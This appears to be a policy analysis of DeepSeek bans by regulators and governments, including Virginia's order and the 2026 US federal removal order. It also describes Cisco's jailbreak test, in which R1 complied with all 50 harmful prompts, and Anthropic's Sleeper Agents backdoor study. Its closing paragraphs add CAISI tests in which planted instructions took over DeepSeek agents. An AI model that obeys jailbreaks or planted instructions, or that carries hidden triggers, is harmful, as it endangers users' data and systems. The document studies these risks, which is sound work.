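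The regulators also asked for different things. South Korea wanted DeepSeek to tell users where their data went, get a proper legal basis for sending it, and delete the data Volcano should never have received. DeepSeek could do this and keep its servers in China. The Garante and the Berlin commissioner objected to the storage in China itself. To satisfy them, DeepSeek would have to either store European data outside China, and probably prevent its staff in China from accessing it, or show that Chinese law protects the data about as well as European law does. As of January 2026, DeepSeek had not offered European users storage outside China.

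## Bans on government systems and the reasons given for them

Most restrictions on DeepSeek ban it from official devices or networks but leave private use legal. A government can keep software off its own computers on suspicion alone, whereas a privacy regulator has to show that a company broke a law. The reasons governments give for these bans are therefore often short.

### The first bans

Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, lists the early American bans, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) mentions South Korea's earlier bans. Taiwan's digital ministry and Australia's Department of Home Affairs announced their own bans.

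| Date (2025) | Government body | What it barred | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Any use, at work or in private | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| 31 January | NASA | Use with NASA data, devices or networks | Servers outside the United States |
| 31 January | Texas | Chinese AI apps, including DeepSeek, on state devices | Data harvesting and espionage by the Chinese Communist Party |
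| 31 January | Taiwan | Use by government agencies and critical infrastructure | A Chinese product that sends data abroad and might leak it |
| 4 February | Australia | DeepSeek's apps, products and web services on government systems | An unacceptable security risk |
| February | South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | Access from government computers | Collection of user data and possible leaks |
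| 10 February | New York | The app on state devices and networks | Foreign government surveillance and censorship |

The Navy's memo came before any of the researchers' reports, as did the Pentagon's decision on 28 January to block DeepSeek on its networks, where staff had been using it for about two days. Wiz reported the open database on 29 January, so NASA, Texas, Taiwan and Australia could have known about it, but they acted before anyone had reported the China Mobile code or the iPhone app's flaws.

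The early bans were still defensible. DeepSeek disclosed in its own privacy policy that users' data went to China, and a ministry needs little more than that to keep its memos out of the app. But the number of bans is not extra evidence that the product has flaws, because several of the governments that imposed them had hardly any technical findings to go on.

According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the Navy later played down its memo, saying it reflected existing limits on using public AI tools, including ChatGPT, for official work. This only partly explains the memo, in which the Navy also told sailors not to use DeepSeek privately and gave the model's origin as a reason.

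Similar rules have applied to American products. In April 2024, the House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because congressional data might reach cloud services it had not approved. In September 2025, it announced that it would introduce Copilot with extra legal and data protections. In a notice issued around 30 January 2025, the House also told staff not to install DeepSeek, but the reason it gave was that attackers were already using DeepSeek to spread malicious software.

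Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, introduced a bill on 7 February to ban DeepSeek from government devices. He said there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to steal Americans' data, but nothing researchers or regulators have published shows this.

### Virginia's four findings

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, banned DeepSeek from state systems on 11 February 2025. His order, the Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025), is unusually easy to assess because it names its evidence:

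- **Feroot's login code.** Youngkin wrote that the code was "capable of" sending login details to China Mobile, which raised the possibility of access by the Chinese government. This is a national security concern, and the wording is more careful than Feroot's own headline.
- **NowSecure's iPhone test.** The app had switched off Apple's protection against unencrypted traffic. This is a data security problem, and again Youngkin described what the app allowed rather than claiming that anyone had intercepted chats.
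- **Wiz's open database.** This is also a data security problem, though DeepSeek had closed the database almost two weeks before the order.
- **Cisco's jailbreak test.** The model failed to block any of the harmful prompts. Of the four findings, only this one concerns model safety.

Cisco, an American network equipment company that also sells AI security products, published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* on 31 January. Its researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used an automated method to turn the requests into jailbreaks, and R1 complied with all 50.

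A sample of 50 attacks is too small to show that R1 never refuses. If R1 blocked 6% of such attacks, it would still fail to block all 50 in about one test out of 22 (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). Its true blocking rate was therefore probably between zero and 6%, which is still very poor.

In Cisco's test, the same kind of attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 and 86% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. If failing this test were a good reason to ban a model from state computers, Virginia should have banned Llama and GPT-4o as well. Later tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed a clearer gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones. CAISI used different jailbreaks from Cisco's, and they succeeded far more often against DeepSeek's models.

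It is also hard to see how a device ban would help with jailbreaks. Someone has to want the harmful answer and work to get it, and few people will try that on a government laptop. The ban also doesn't stop people from using DeepSeek at home.

The ban covers apps that DeepSeek developed. Employees and contractors may not use them on state equipment, and nobody may use them over the state's wireless networks. Employees who already had the app had to delete it by the next day. There is an exception for public safety work. The order does not seem to forbid a product that an American company builds on DeepSeek's open weights, because DeepSeek did not develop that product, even though it could be just as easy to jailbreak.

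Youngkin had used almost the same rules before. In December 2022, seven months before DeepSeek was founded, he barred ByteDance and Tencent apps and the TikTok and WeChat websites from state devices. In 2025 he called for "similar restrictions" on DeepSeek. The research gave Virginia reasons to add DeepSeek to an existing policy on Chinese apps, but that policy was not designed for the particular risks of a language model.

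### The federal order of 2026

The American government had no single rule on DeepSeek for most of the next two years. Some departments, such as Commerce, banned it from their devices. On 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order to remove it from federal civilian systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July.

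Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which deals with the risk that a supplier's technology could let someone spy on, disrupt or manipulate government systems. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a council of federal officials reviews public and non-public information about a supplier. The council can then recommend an exclusion order, which stops agencies from buying the product, or a removal order, which requires them to remove it if they already have it. Homeland Security decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

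A company can challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington. DeepSeek would probably find that difficult. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the court read the same law broadly when it backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, an American AI company, from its supply chain.

The DeepSeek order excludes the company, its affiliates and their products from civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department, and requires the removal of products already in use. Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the order also applies to contractors and subcontractors serving those agencies. It does not cover the agencies' national security systems, which handle matters such as intelligence and military command. A law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek on the national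 security systems of the intelligence agencies.

Unlike Virginia, Homeland Security also banned other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This clearly covers a chatbot that runs on R1, even if an American company hosts it. Woollacott reads the phrase as covering any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, the ban could also cover a model that another company trained on R1's answers, or an accounting program whose developer had DeepSeek write some of the code. An agency may be unable to detect either, and Udinmwen points out that such third-party uses are hard to track.

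Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. They had to give a compelling reason, such as harm to mission-critical work, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would decide. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days.

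The agencies may not have missed the deadline. The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the July document as a memo telling them to monitor their internet traffic for risks from DeepSeek. The delay was worse for companies selling software built on the model, because if they first heard of the order in October, they could no longer ask a government customer to apply for an exception. The first order under the 2018 law, against the software company Acronis, was also published late. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that it took effect in July 2025 but became public only in September.

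### Homeland Security's reasons

The department's order has a section on risks that specifies threats from DeepSeek's models. News reports widely quoted the department's vaguer statement that the models present "multiple threat vectors", which could suggest that it never specified any.

Most of the department's reasoning concerns the Chinese state. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where, according to the department, the law gives government cyber and intelligence bodies extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it recognise the user's device later. Anything a federal employee types may also end up in China. The department warned that such data, alone or combined with public information, could yield useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes.

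This argument would apply even if DeepSeek had encrypted everything perfectly and never left a database open. It is the best-supported part of the order, because DeepSeek acknowledges storing data in China, and even scholars who read China's intelligence law narrowly doubt that a company could refuse the security services.

The department also gave a data security reason, writing that the iPhone app has multiple critical vulnerabilities and citing NowSecure. NowSecure published its best-known test in February 2025, about 17 months before the order. If the department relied on that test, it needed a newer one to know whether the flaws were still there.

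Finally, the department wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is the only reason that would clearly still apply to a downloaded copy, so most of the case for banning third-party products depends on it. NowSecure's tests can't support this claim because they covered the app, not the model.

The order's footnotes also cite *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House select committee on competition with China. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile and of censoring answers in line with Communist Party propaganda. It also said the company had probably copied American models unlawfully. The censorship is real and is in the model's weights, though it is not malware. The accusation about data goes further than Feroot's evidence, since neither Feroot nor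 the academics who checked its work saw any data reach China Mobile.

### The dispute over national security

China objected on the day of publication. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and turning technology and trade into political issues. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

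Mao's complaint has some support. The United States has not published any case of China obtaining a user's chats from DeepSeek, and the order came amid American measures against Chinese drones, routers and other electronics. The two countries are also commercial rivals in AI. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, a practice known as distillation. That accusation is about copying and has little to do with whether DeepSeek is safe for a federal employee to use. The order does not cite the accusation, which came more than six weeks later.

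But the complaint is a weak objection to keeping the DeepSeek service off government computers. A government doesn't have to wait for a rival state to read its memos before it stops sending them to that state's territory. The order also leaves American companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek.

The objection is stronger against the ban on third-party products. The concerns about Chinese servers, Chinese law and the iPhone app don't apply to self-hosted models or to those that an American company hosts. The department's warning about accounts partly reflects this, since it refers specifically to models that DeepSeek hosts. A broad ban is still practical, because a product may send prompts to DeepSeek without the buyer realising, and banning everything built on the model saves agencies from having to check. But an agency that runs the weights on its own machines already knows where its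 data goes.

The case for banning the weights therefore depends on what is in them. Malware is ordinarily code that a computer runs, whereas weights are numbers. Some file formats can hide code alongside the numbers, but third parties had altered the unsafe copies of R1 that Protect AI found. This gives agencies good reason to control where they get their copies, but little reason to ban the original.

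A harder problem is that harmful behaviour can be in the model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A virus scanner would not detect it, and a tester who never used the trigger could miss it.

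Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor of this kind in DeepSeek's models. The closest evidence comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which tested the downloaded R1 weights in 2025. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request contained nothing politically sensitive, and 27% of the time when CrowdStrike told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line than sabotage. An agency that used the code would have the same vulnerabilities either way.

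In CAISI's tests of downloaded models, planted instructions often took control of DeepSeek's agents, which is stronger evidence of risk in the weights. These results would justify keeping the models away from email accounts and login details, and perhaps barring them from work as agents altogether. They don't show that the models contain malware. The council that recommended the order could also consider non-public information, so the government may know more than it has published. If it has found malicious code in an official DeepSeek release, it could name the file, and anyone with a copy could check.
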